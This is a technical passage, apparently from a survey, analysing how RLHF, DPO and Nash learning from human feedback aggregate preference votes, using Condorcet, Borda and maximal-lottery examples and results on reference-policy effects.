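Hollender and Kraiczy show that uniform directions alone are not enough, using a counterexample in which a comparison's length depends on its direction. Lengths can vary within a fixed limit without harm if their distribution is the same for every direction and annotator. A developer can also equalise lengths by rescaling each difference in the loss. Uniform directions are much harder to achieve, because real answers differ in some ways far more often than in others.

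Pairwise majority consistency can fail even with these ideal data. If 51 per cent of annotators have one set of weights and 49 per cent another, the property requires θ to follow the larger group exactly, but the fit produces a compromise. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this requirement is desirable here, since a tiny shift in opinion would change the result completely.

### Finer representations and cycles

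More features let a reward model distinguish more answers, but this can also expose preferences that no score can express. Dong and colleagues describe the two effects with an exact formula. Let φ be the model's representation, and let P_φ be the vote share on a pair after averaging over all pairs that φ treats as identical. The loss in excess of the lowest possible value is then

average KL(P ‖ P_φ) + average KL(P_φ ‖ σ(r(y) − r(y′))).

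The first term, the embedding loss, measures how much is lost when the model treats different answers as the same. The second, the agreement cost, measures how badly the scores fit the votes that remain visible.

In Ana, Bob and Carla's cycle, if the representation distinguishes all three colours, the best scores are equal and the excess loss is about 0.057 per comparison, all of it agreement cost. If the representation cannot distinguish red from green, blue's win over one and loss to the other average out to an even split, which equal scores fit perfectly. The agreement cost is then zero and the embedding loss is about 0.057, so the total excess loss is unchanged, but the agreement cost no longer reflects the cycle.

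Dong and colleagues prove that a lower bound on the first term falls and a lower bound on the second rises as the representation becomes finer. They do not prove that the agreement cost itself always rises. In their experiments, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

The formula alone does not imply that result. If a finer representation keeps all the distinctions of a coarser one, and the scores can be any function of it, the model can still produce the same scores, so the lowest possible total loss cannot rise. A minimum at an intermediate level of detail would have to come from something else, such as limits on the scores, imperfect optimisation or sampling error.

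A reward model that fits the data worse can also give a better voting result. Suppose the model cannot distinguish red from green in the five-person example. Blue then gets 60 per cent of the votes against the merged pair and scores highest, as Condorcet's principle requires. But the model predicts an even split between red and green, when all five people prefer red, so its total excess loss is about twice that of the free-score fit, which ranks red first.

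### When a low loss guarantees a correct ranking

Training minimises a smooth loss, whereas a majority guarantee concerns which answer scores higher. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ask whether a nearly minimal loss ensures few ranking errors. A guarantee of this kind has roughly the form

excess ranking error ≤ Γ(excess loss),

where Γ should approach zero as the excess loss does. (The full version also allows for the limits of the network class.)

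They prove that no such bound is useful for a class of networks that can rank any single pair correctly but gives some pairs nearly equal scores whatever the parameters. Suppose two answers are so similar that no network in the class can separate their scores by more than 0.01, and everyone prefers the second. The best attainable logistic loss is 0.688. A model that gives every answer a score of zero has a loss of 0.693, almost as good, but it has not learned the preference. Under Mohri and Zhong's convention this tie is an error, so the error rate is 100 per cent. As the answers become more similar, the gap in loss shrinks to zero but the error rate stays the same. A bound that covers every possible dataset must therefore allow an error rate of 100 per cent even when the excess loss is zero.

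The theorem's worst case puts all the data on one pair of near-identical answers, where a mistake may not matter much. The theorem therefore does not show that trained networks rank most answers badly.

A minimum gap γ between the two answers' scores would restore the bound. For DPO, the excess ranking error is then at most the excess loss divided by βγ, with the same allowance for the network class. But a network whose scores vary continuously with the prompt cannot always keep such a gap. If it prefers one answer on some prompts and the other on different prompts, the two scores must be equal at some prompt in between. Mohri and Zhong therefore change the loss to penalise small gaps, and they reduce the required gap for answers with similar meanings.

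The guarantee can also hold when the data is finite. If the labels never contradict one another and some network in the class reproduces them all, a network with low enough loss ranks every training pair correctly. With N equally weighted comparisons, each error or tie adds at least (log 2)/N to the average loss, so a network with an average loss below that value makes no errors or ties. Mohri and Zhong prove their version by scaling up the scores until every gap is large. This requires a class with no limit on the size of its scores, unlike the class in their negative result, so the guarantee does not come from finite data alone.

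The condition on labels severely restricts how the theorem applies to voting. Pooled votes that split 60/40 contradict one another, so the theorem does not cover them. It covers majority labels or single labels that contain no cycle, although single labels may not reflect the majority.

### Limits of the policy network

In RLHF, the reward network or the policy network can have too little capacity. DPO trains only a policy network, whose log-probabilities also serve as scores. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) considers the two limits separately. If the reward network cannot represent the true reward but the policy network can represent the best policy, DPO has the advantage because it can fit that policy directly.

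*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies the reverse case, in which the reward is accurate but the policy is limited. The equivalence between DPO and RLHF assumes that the policy can take any form. When it can't, DPO finds the policy whose implied scores best match the votes, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data.

In their example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. B is the Condorcet winner, with 73 per cent of the votes against A and 88 per cent against C. The reference policy gives each answer equally often. The policy has one parameter, t, and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^t, e^(−t) and 1, so it can raise A's probability only by lowering B's. The table shows the result with β = 10 when nearly all the comparisons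 are between A and C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| DPO | 37% | 30% | 33% |
| RLHF with the true reward | 32% | 35% | 33% |

DPO correctly learns that A beats C, but it can express this only by making B less likely. The average reward falls below that of the reference policy, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. If all three pairs appear equally often, DPO makes B more likely instead. It makes B less likely only when the data contain more than about 3.65 comparisons of A and C for each comparison of the other pairs.

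Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds a correction to each answer's score during training, much like those in the linear program above. It allows only corrections that would not affect the RLHF solution when the policy stays near its starting point. After AuxDPO training on general preference data, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, compared with 27 per cent after DPO and 25 per cent before training. These results support the method's practical value but do not measure agreement with majorities.

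RLHF with a perfect reward model never lowers the average reward if it finds the best available policy, but it can still make the Condorcet winner less likely. Suppose the policy's one parameter, t, moves probability between A and C instead, giving A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^t, 1 and e^(−t). With no penalty, the average reward is highest when the policy gives A 67 per cent of the time, B 24 per cent and C 9 per cent. The average reward rises from 1 to 1.15, but the probability of B, the Condorcet winner, falls from 33 to 24 per cent. This happens even though the reward model ranks B first, because the policy cannot favour B.

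*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that when the policy class does not contain the target policy, the policy that best fits the preferences need not be the closest one to the target. Showing that the two are close requires a further condition on the loss.

Restricted policies also complicate NLHF. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the NLHF game, with a penalty for leaving the reference policy, has exactly one equilibrium if the players can choose any distribution over answers. Networks usually cannot produce every distribution, and the average of two networks' outputs may not be the output of any single network. *DUEL* (2026), which studies a competitive training game for image-reasoning models, proves that an equilibrium exists when the parameters are bounded and the payoff is continuous. But that equilibrium may be a random mixture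 of networks. The analysis in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) assumes finite sets of policies and possible answers.

Ana, Bob and Carla's votes show why a mixture of policies may be necessary. Suppose there is no penalty and the only available policies are always returning red, always returning green and always returning blue. Each policy loses to one of the others, so the only equilibrium is to choose among the three at random. This problem does not arise if there is a Condorcet winner and the class contains a policy that always returns it, because no rival can then win more than half the time. A language model gives every text some positive probability, so it can approach such a policy but never reach it.

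## Training against pairwise preferences instead of a score

Giving each answer a single score causes two of the problems described so far. Scores cannot represent a cycle, and fitting them to pooled votes produces a Borda ranking. NLHF instead keeps the vote on each pair of answers and trains the policy against those votes. Its target is Condorcet-consistent if the votes are exact, the list of answers is finite and there is no penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

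### A game between two policies

The method that Munos and colleagues introduced has three steps.

1. Fit the preference model, which estimates P(y over y′) for any two answers to a prompt. It can start as a language model prompted to choose between answers, and then learn from human comparisons. As in reward fitting, training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, but the estimates no longer have to follow from one score per answer.
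2. Set up a game. Two policies, π and π′, answer the same prompt. The payoff to π is the chance that a random person prefers its answer, P(π over π′) = Σ π(y) · π′(y′) · P(y over y′), summed over all pairs of answers. The payoff to π′ is 1 minus this.
3. Train π towards the policy with the best worst case, max over π of min over π′ of P(π over π′). When both players use such a policy, neither can gain by switching, so the game is at an equilibrium.

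Munos and colleagues argue that a preference model depends much less than a reward model on which answers the developer samples. With enough labels on every pair and a flexible enough network, the preference model's estimate for blue over red is 60 per cent whether green makes up a third of the sample or a tenth. The same change in green's share reverses a reward model's ranking of blue and red. The advantage is smaller in practice, because the network must estimate the vote on pairs that nobody compared, and a network of limited capacity fits the most frequent pairs best.

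### Why the equilibrium is a maximal lottery

The margin of y over y′ is M(y, y′) = 2P(y over y′) − 1. The payoff is therefore

P(π over π′) = ½ + ½ · Σ π(y) · π′(y′) · M(y, y′).

Halving the margins and adding a constant does not change which policy is best, so NLHF and the game played for margins have the same solution. By symmetry, that solution has an average margin of at least zero against every opponent, which is the definition of a maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove this with ties included, counting each tie as half a vote. If undecided annotators choose at random, ties are already counted this way in the recorded choices.

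Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in the 1960s, and Peter Fishburn developed it in the 1980s. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) notes that Kreweras's version was majoritarian, meaning it used only the winner of each contest, not the size of the majority.

A short argument shows that a Condorcet winner c gets all the probability. A policy that always returns c wins at least half the votes against any opponent. Any other policy π does worse against an opponent that always returns c, because its share of the votes is

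½ · π(c) + Σ π(y) · P(y over c), summed over the answers y other than c.

P(y over c) is below ½ for every y other than c, so the total is below ½ unless π(c) = 1. Always returning c is therefore the only policy that never gets less than ½.

For the five people, always answering "blue" guarantees 50 per cent of the votes, always answering "red" guarantees 40 per cent, and always answering "green" guarantees none. An even mixture of red and blue gets 45 per cent against blue. Removing green from the list or adding four wordings of "red" changes nothing, because blue beats them all.

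Liu and colleagues prove the converse for votes without ties. If there is no Condorcet winner, every equilibrium policy gives positive probability to at least three answers.

### A cycle with unequal margins

Suppose A beats B by a margin of a, B beats C by b, and C beats A by c. The maximal lottery gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to b, c and a, so each answer's probability depends on the margin between the other two. Against an opponent that always returns A, B loses by a and C wins by c. Weighting these margins by c for B and a for C gives −c · a and a · c, which cancel. The same happens against B and C.

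In a group of 20 people, eight share Ana's ranking (red, blue, green), seven share Bob's (green, red, blue) and five share Carla's (blue, green, red). Red beats blue by 15 to 5, blue beats green by 13 to 7, and green beats red by 12 to 8. As fractions of the group, the margins are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| | People who rank it first | Borda score | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 40% | 0.575 | 30% |
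| Green | 35% | 0.475 | 50% |
| Blue | 25% | 0.45 | 20% |

Red has the most first-place votes and the highest Borda score, but the lottery gives green the most probability because only green beats red. A policy that returned red more often and green less often would lose to an opponent that always returned green. The lottery therefore represents more than one group without giving each group its proportional share.

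For a longer list, a linear program finds the lottery. It chooses the probabilities p(y) that maximise v, subject to Σ p(y) · M(y, z) ≥ v for every answer z. The program is easy to solve for 64 answers but impossible to solve over all the texts a model could write, so training has to approximate the solution.

Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium changes smoothly as the population changes, whereas the highest-scoring answer can switch abruptly. In their example, the combined preferences of three types of people form a nearly even cycle. Making one type slightly rarer changes the equilibrium probabilities only slightly, but it determines which answer a reward model scores highest.

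This smoothness holds only while no majority reverses. Suppose one of the seven people with Bob's ranking moves red above green, so green now beats red by only 11 to 9. The lottery becomes 56 per cent green, 33 per cent red and 11 per cent blue. If two more people do the same, red beats green by 11 to 9 and becomes the Condorcet winner, and its probability jumps to 100 per cent.

The lottery can change a lot even without such a reversal. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses these lotteries to rank AI models from users' votes. In its example with two language groups, changing the groups' proportions shifts the lottery even though every majority keeps its direction.

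Adding an answer can also change the outcome. Without green, red beats blue by 15 to 5 and gets all the probability. When green is added, red's probability falls to 30 per cent. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a theorem by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only rule to satisfy probabilistic versions of Arrow's conditions, under certain assumptions about how people compare lotteries. The theorem's independence condition means that green cannot affect how the group compares two lotteries over red and blue alone, but green can still change which lottery is best overall.

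### Red, green and blue in a real language model

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma 2 2B, a pretrained model with about two billion parameters and no instruction tuning. They prompted the model to choose a favourite colour from a list. For each population, they generated 2,048 comparisons by repeatedly choosing two colours and a random person to judge them.

They trained one copy of the model with RLHF, using another copy as the reward model, and trained a third copy with Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), an algorithm from the NLHF family. The table shows the approximate results.

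| Population | RLHF | SPO |
|---|---|---|
| The five people, with red, green and blue | Red nearly always | Blue nearly always |
| The same five people, with red and blue only | Blue nearly always | Blue nearly always |
| Ana, Bob and Carla's cycle | Green every time | Each colour about a third of the time |

All six results match the theory. RLHF's choice of green in the cycle is arbitrary because the three Borda scores are equal, so chance differences in the sample or the training determine which colour comes first. The comparison with and without green supports only the claim that SPO's output stays the same when the new answer loses to blue. A new answer that beat blue would have changed SPO's output too, so the comparison doesn't support independence of irrelevant alternatives in general.

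The set-up was favourable to SPO. The experiment looked up each pair's vote share in the dataset rather than using a trained preference model. With about 680 comparisons per pair, the sampling error in a 60 per cent share is about two percentage points, so there was little risk of getting a majority wrong. Any listed colour automatically beat any text not on the list. The researchers also set the initial penalty for leaving the reference policy to zero and filled 10 per cent of each training batch with colours drawn evenly from the list.

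The experiment therefore shows that self-play can move a real network to the right equilibrium when there are three answers and the votes are almost exact. It does not test whether a learned preference model would be accurate enough. RLHF's choice of red in the first test is unlikely to be due to errors in its reward network, because exact Borda scores give the same result.

### Which errors in the preference model matter

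Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, replace the payoff P(y over y′) with Ψ(P(y over y′)), where Ψ is any function of the vote share. Ψ can also describe a systematic error in the preference model, by mapping the true share to the estimate. They assume that no two different answers tie and prove two main conditions.

**Condorcet consistency** holds if and only if Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) for every t above ½ and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for every t below ½. Ψ does not have to be increasing. The proof resembles the one for ordinary NLHF. Returning the Condorcet winner guarantees the first player at least Ψ(½). If the first player ever returns anything else, an opponent that always returns the winner keeps the first player's average payoff below Ψ(½).

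**Smith consistency** requires every answer with positive probability to be in the Smith set. If Ψ is continuous at ½, Smith consistency also requires Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½) for every t, so the payoffs for the two orders of a pair must have the same sum for every pair. If a preference model gives ½ when comparing an answer with itself, its estimates for the two orders must add up to 1.

The first condition allows the preference model to misestimate the size of a majority, but not which option the majority prefers. The table shows the equilibria for the colour example as the estimate of blue's share varies and red's share against green stays at 100 per cent.

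| Estimate for blue over red | Estimate for blue over green | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | Blue 100% |
| 95% | 51% | Blue 100% |
| 49% | 60% | Red 100% |
| 60% | 49% | Blue 82%, green 16%, red 2% |

The 35-point error in the second row leaves the output unchanged, but the 11-point error in the third row reverses it. If the true share for blue over red were 51 per cent, an error of two points would be enough to reverse the output.

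No group of people with consistent rankings could produce the estimates in the last row. Everyone prefers red to green, so anyone who prefers blue to red must also prefer blue to green. Blue's share against green must therefore be at least 60 per cent. A preference model that estimates each pair separately can violate this constraint. The resulting cycle gives green 16 per cent of the probability, although all five people prefer red to green.

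Sparse labels are as much of a problem for NLHF as for RLHF. If 52 per cent of a population prefers blue to red, a random sample of 100 labels has a majority for red about 31 per cent of the time. If each pair of colours has only one label on a single prompt, and the preference model reproduces those labels exactly, the equilibrium on average gives red a probability of 48 per cent, blue 44 per cent and green 8 per cent.

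Pooling labels across many similar prompts leads a reward model to rank red first, but it helps NLHF because NLHF models pairs. If opinion splits the same way on all the prompts, the preference model's estimate for blue over red approaches 60 per cent, and the equilibrium is always blue.

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, call a policy's reliance on very small majorities "fragile consensus". To address it, they let the opponent choose both the competing policy and the table of votes, as long as the table's total KL divergence from the estimated votes is at most ρ. The first player looks for the policy that does best in the worst case.

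Suppose there are only two answers, the estimate for blue over red is 51 per cent, and ρ = 0.0008, which allows any share from about 49 to 53 per cent. Without a penalty for leaving the reference policy, always answering "blue" guarantees 49 per cent of the votes. Answering "blue" 75 per cent of the time and "red" otherwise guarantees 49.25 per cent, the best possible. On close votes, the method therefore splits the probability between answers instead of giving it all to the estimated Condorcet winner. Where the estimate is reliable, this means sometimes giving the less popular answer to raise the worst-case share by only 0.25 percentage points.

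### Why the two orders must agree

Smith consistency can fail even when the model gets the direction of every majority right. Suppose three answers, red, green and blue, form a cycle in which each majority is two thirds, and a fourth answer, grey, loses to each of them by 51 to 49. The Smith set is then red, green and blue.

Suppose one response beats another by a two-thirds majority, and the preference model estimates 0.55 for the winner over the loser but 0.30 for the loser over the winner. Both estimates are on the correct side of ½, but they add up to 0.85 instead of 1. The model's other estimates are exact. The first player's average payoffs are then as follows.

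| First player's policy | Opponent picks red, green or blue at random | Opponent returns grey |
|---|---|---|
| Picks red, green or blue at random | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Returns grey | 0.49 | 0.50 |

At equilibrium, the first player always answers grey, even though a majority would prefer any other answer. The low estimates make the answers in the cycle look riskier than grey, which loses only narrowly to every other answer.

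Estimates that add up to more than 1 cause a different failure. Shi and colleagues give an example with two cycles of three answers, where every answer in the first cycle narrowly beats every answer in the second. If the two estimates for a two-thirds majority are 0.8 and 0.4, and the narrow majorities are 51 to 49, an equilibrium policy gives the second cycle 42.5 per cent of the probability.

The proof that ordinary NLHF is Smith-consistent shows why complementary estimates prevent both failures. If a policy sometimes returns answers outside the Smith set, an opponent can use the same policy restricted to answers inside the set. When both players return answers from inside, the payoffs for the two orders of each pair sum to 1, so the average payoff is ½. When the first player returns an answer from outside, its payoff is below ½. Its overall payoff is therefore below ½, but an equilibrium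 policy gets at least ½ against any opponent.

Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use do not guarantee complementary estimates. The two estimates can disagree if, for example, the model favors whichever answer comes first, a known bias of model judges. A developer can ensure complementary estimates by running the model twice on each pair, once in each order, and averaging the estimate for y over y′ with 1 minus the estimate for y′ over y. In the example with grey, this gives 0.625 and 0.375, and grey's probability falls to zero.

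The log-odds payoff Ψ(t) = log(t / (1 − t)) meets both conditions as long as no vote is unanimous. If the population fits the Bradley-Terry model, this payoff equals r(y) − r(y′), and the best policy maximises the reward, as in RLHF. RLHF's failure on the colours therefore comes from reducing the votes to single scores, not from measuring preferences in log-odds.

### Why no smooth payoff matches the split in opinion

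Changing the payoff does not achieve preference matching, in which answers split in the same proportions as opinion. If the population fits the Bradley-Terry model, the highest-scoring answer is the Condorcet winner, so any Condorcet-consistent payoff returns it every time. Shi and colleagues prove that giving up Condorcet consistency does not help either.

Let p be the distribution the developer wants, with every p(y) above zero. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the vote on y and z depends only on the ratio p(y)/p(z), so a payoff based on votes has the form f(p(y)/p(z)). When both players return the same answer, the payoff is a constant C. The theorem requires f to be smooth and the same for every p and every number of answers n. It also requires the equilibrium to be unique and equal to p. The proof has four steps.

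1. At a unique equilibrium of this kind, p must earn the same average payoff against every answer z. Otherwise, some other policy would also be an equilibrium.
2. Choose two answers, z and z′, and move a tiny amount of probability between two other answers. The payoffs against z and z′ must change by the same amount. Since this holds for every p, the derivative of x · f(x) must be constant, which gives f(x) = A/x + B for some constants A and B.
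3. With this f, the average payoff against z is B + (C + (n − 1)A − B) · p(z). It is the same for every z and every p only if B = C + (n − 1)A.
4. The constants cannot depend on n, so A must be zero and B must equal C. Every payoff is then C, every policy is an equilibrium, and p is not unique.

A payoff that depends on n, the number of possible answers, does work. The payoff is n − 1 when the two answers are the same, and −P(z over y)/P(y over z) when answer y is compared with a different answer z. With two answers and a 60/40 split in favor of blue over red, matching answers give 1, blue against red gives −0.67, and red against blue gives −1.5. A policy that picks blue 60% of the time averages zero against either answer, and any other policy does worse against one of them. For a language model, however, n is the number of possible texts, which is unknown and enormous.

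Shi and colleagues do not settle whether matching is possible with a payoff that is continuous but not smooth, or with a penalty for leaving the reference policy.

### Approaching the equilibrium through self-play

A developer cannot solve the game over all possible texts, so practical algorithms train a policy against opponents derived from itself. In each round, the policy writes an answer, an opponent writes another, and the preference model's estimate serves as the reward for a reinforcement learning update. The algorithms differ mainly in their choice of opponent:

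- Nash-MD uses a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy, which multiplies powers of their probabilities and rescales the result.
- Nash-EMA uses a moving average of the policy's past parameters.
- SPO draws several answers from the current policy and rewards each one with its average share of the votes against the others.

SPO's reward is a Borda score computed against answers sampled from the policy itself. SPO can still lead to the Condorcet winner because the mix of sampled answers changes during training, and red outscores blue only while green makes up more than 20 per cent of that mix.

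Suppose a policy starts with equal probabilities, and each update multiplies every colour's probability by e raised to its current score, then rescales the total to 1. Red leads at first and climbs to about 46 per cent, while green falls below 20 per cent on the third update. Blue overtakes red on the seventh update and passes 99 per cent after about 54. RLHF with a fixed reward model never switches to blue, because its scores still reflect the original sample. Self-play can also favour red if it stops too early. If a run stops sampling blue, it gets no comparisons showing that blue beats red, which is why including all three colours in every batch helped for Gemma.

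Self-play has more trouble when preferences form a cycle. If the policy returns red too often in the 20-person example, green gets the highest reward. As green becomes more common, the highest reward moves to blue and then back to red. Simple updates can keep circling even though the average of the past policies approaches the equilibrium. Using that average would mean storing many past versions of a large network and choosing one at random for each answer. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the latest policy converges only with careful, conservative updates.

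The main convergence results use different assumptions.

| Result | What approaches the equilibrium | Important conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD, by Munos and colleagues | The latest policy | A separate probability for every answer, a known preference model, and a penalty for leaving the reference policy |
| Robust game, by Ahmed and colleagues | The average over training | A finite list of answers, a penalty, and an easier game that approximates the original |
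| Optimistic updates without a penalty | The latest policy | An equilibrium that gives every answer some probability |

*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies a variant of the multiplicative update above that also uses a prediction of the next round's payoffs. If some equilibrium gives every answer positive probability, then after an initial period the algorithm's distance from equilibrium shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. This condition holds for the three-colour cycles. It fails whenever there is a Condorcet winner, because the only equilibrium then gives every other answer zero probability, so the theorem does not cover the case in which Condorcet consistency matters.

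Munos and colleagues' proof covers preferences with a Condorcet winner, but the penalty changes the equilibrium, so the winner no longer gets all the probability. The proof also treats the policy as a table with one adjustable entry per answer. For the deep networks that developers train, Munos and colleagues offer gradient-based versions of their algorithms and experimental results, but no proof of convergence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) contrasts their assumption of a known preference model with later work by Ye and colleagues, who learn the model but assume that it belongs to a finite class.

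## The effect of the starting model, and results from real training

When training penalizes departures from the reference policy, the model's answers depend on the starting model as well as the votes. An answer that beats every rival by majority can still be rare after training because the starting model almost never gave it. Holliday and colleagues derive the target policies of DPO and NLHF on a fixed list of answers, prove which voting properties those policies have, and compare the policies with models they trained.

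### Voting rules with a prior

Both methods multiply the reference policy's probability for each answer by a factor that reflects the votes. The reference policy therefore works like a Bayesian prior, a starting belief that is revised by evidence. For DPO, as for RLHF, the factor is e^(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the fitted Bradley-Terry score, so the factor depends only on the votes and β.

In the penalised version of NLHF, both players pay for leaving the reference policy. The payoff to π is

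P(π over π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref),

where τ sets the price. At the game's single equilibrium, both players use the same policy, which satisfies

π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(M(y, π)/(2τ)).

Here M(y, π) is the average margin of y against an answer drawn from π. The equation describes a fixed point because π appears on both sides. The factor for one answer therefore depends on how often the policy gives each of the others. As τ approaches zero, the solutions approach the maximal lotteries of the game without the penalty.

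### How rare a Condorcet winner can start

Suppose the starting model almost never answers "green", so only the five people's preferences between blue and red matter. Blue's margin over red is 0.2. At τ = 0.01, NLHF multiplies blue's odds against red by e^(0.2/0.02) = e^10, or about 22,000. If the starting model gives blue a millionth of red's probability, the final odds are about 0.022 to 1, so blue gets only about 2 per cent of the probability even though it is the Condorcet winner.

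Munos and colleagues tried four values of τ in their experiments on summaries and reported results at 0.008. With the same starting model, these values would have very different effects on blue:

| τ | Factor for blue against red | Blue's final probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 2% |
| 0.008 | 270,000 | 21% |
| 0.005 | 490 million | 99.8% |

A similar threshold holds for any number of answers. Let c be a Condorcet winner whose smallest margin is m. Let q be its probability under the reference policy and p its probability at the NLHF equilibrium.

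1. Take logarithms in the fixed-point equation. A policy's average margin against itself is zero, which makes the normalising constant equal to e^(−KL(π ‖ π_ref)). Hence log(p/q) = M(c, π)/(2τ) + KL(π ‖ π_ref).
2. The winner beats everything else by at least m, so M(c, π) ≥ m(1 − p).
3. Treating all the other answers as one can only reduce the divergence, so KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≥ p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).
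4. Substitute both bounds into step 1 and divide by 1 − p. The result is

p/(1 − p) ≥ e^(m/(2τ)) · q/(1 − q).

The winner is therefore guaranteed at least half the probability if its starting odds against everything else are at least e^(−m/(2τ)). For blue at τ = 0.01, a starting probability of about 0.0045 per cent is enough. The inequality also shows that exact NLHF never makes a Condorcet winner less likely than it was at the start.

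DPO has no such guarantee. In the fit to the five people's pooled votes, red leads blue by about 0.305, so training at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of red over blue by about 21, whatever the starting model. A model that starts with blue at 95 per cent and red at 5 per cent ends with red slightly ahead.

When there are only two possible answers, DPO favours the majority's choice. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) state in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that if a share α of people prefer one answer, RLHF and DPO multiply its odds by (α/(1 − α))^(1/β). The next table shows how many times likelier the starting model can make the minority's answer than the majority's before training fails to put the majority's answer ahead.

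| Majority | DPO, β = 0.1 | NLHF, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 60% | 58 | 22,000 |
| 75% | 59,000 | 7 × 10^10 |
| 90% | 3 × 10^9 | 2 × 10^17 |
| 100% | No limit | 5 × 10^21 |

The table shows how steeply the limit rises with the size of the majority. The starting model is most likely to decide the outcome when the vote is close. The table does not show that NLHF is inherently more responsive to votes, because β and τ are on different scales.

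A developer can weaken the prior without giving up variety in the answers. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) separates the KL penalty into two parts, one that pulls the policy towards answers the reference policy favours and one that rewards the policy for spreading its probability, and proposes giving each its own weight. If the pull has half the weight of the reward for spreading, the solution uses the square root of each reference probability, and a handicap of a million to one becomes a thousand to one.

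### Starting probabilities of real answers

A language model commonly gives one whole text a probability a million times lower than another's, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its word pieces. If each piece has a probability of one half on average, an answer that is 70 pieces longer than another is about 10^21 times less likely.

The OpenAI dataset CoVal lets researchers compare such handicaps with real votes. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (*CoVal*, 2026) recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and showed each up to 20 invented prompts on contested matters, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each prompt, participants ranked four answers that a language model had written to reflect different points of view. The 1,399 preference profiles have about 17 voters each.

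For each of three pretrained models (Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral Nemo), Holliday and colleagues computed the probability of each of the four answers and rescaled the four probabilities to add up to 1. They then calculated the exact DPO and NLHF policies and counted the profiles on which at least 1 per cent of the probability moved from one answer to another.

| Method | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | Mistral Nemo |
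|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 (1,320 profiles) | 154 | 167 | 199 |
| NLHF, τ = 0.01 (1,399 profiles) | 215 | 221 | 279 |

On the other 80 to 88 per cent of profiles, the votes of about 17 people barely change the starting distribution. One of Mistral Nemo's starting distributions gives nearly all the probability to a single answer and between 10^−20 and 10^−26 to each of the others.

These figures probably exaggerate how hard it is to change a model in practice. The models had not written the answers themselves, and they had no training as assistants. A developer also rarely cares about one exact text. If voters are indifferent between wordings of "blue", the NLHF threshold applies to the total probability of those wordings, which may be far higher than the probability of any one. A real network that learns to favour one text also favours similar ones.

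Still, reference policies often disagree with the labels, even on standard training data. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that even a reference model that had already gone through preference training gave the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one in about 45 per cent of UltraFeedback pairs.

On such pairs, DPO's training signal becomes weak while the policy still favours the rejected answer. Let Δ be the logarithm of the policy's odds for the preferred answer over the rejected one, and let Δ_ref be the same quantity for the reference policy. The strength of each update is proportional to σ(−β(Δ − Δ_ref)). Suppose β = 1 and the reference policy favours the rejected answer by 20 to 1, so Δ_ref = −3. Once the trained policy favours it by only 2.7 to 1, so Δ = −1, this factor has fallen to 0.12.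 With a neutral reference policy, it would be 0.73 at the same Δ.

After Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with DPO, the model gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 55.9 per cent of evaluation pairs. The figure rose to 60.4 per cent when they changed the loss to treat the reference policy as neutral wherever it gives the rejected answer the higher probability. They acknowledge that this change can amplify wrong labels. The risk is considerable when each pair has only one label, because single labels often contradict the majority and a sensible reference policy might have counteracted some of those errors.

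Chen and colleagues had found similar results for an earlier generation of models, most of which ranked fewer than 60 per cent of pairs correctly. One model, Zephyr 7B DPO, ranked 42 per cent of pairs correctly on the AlpacaFarm dataset, but they calculated that exact optimisation would have achieved between 90 and 100 per cent, depending on β. The penalty therefore explained few of the errors, and most came from training that stopped far from the optimum.

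This seems to conflict with the CoVal calculation, in which the optimum itself hardly moves. One likely reason is that the formula gives an answer an unlimited boost whenever every rater prefers it. Such agreement is common with a few raters and rare with 17 people who disagree about politics. Length also affects the comparison, because raw probabilities favour short answers. Adjusted for length, Zephyr's figure was 54 per cent.

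### When a higher ranking lowers an answer's probability

Holliday and colleagues check three properties of the exact policies. They compare these policies with a Borda rule that multiplies each answer's reference probability by an exponential function of its total Borda votes.

| Property | DPO | NLHF | Borda with a prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity: an answer never loses probability because a voter moves it up | Yes | Only if τ is large enough | Yes |
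| Involvement: an answer never loses probability because a new voter ranks it first, or gains because a new voter ranks it last | No | No | Yes |
| Commutativity: two training stages give the same result in either order | Yes | No | Yes |

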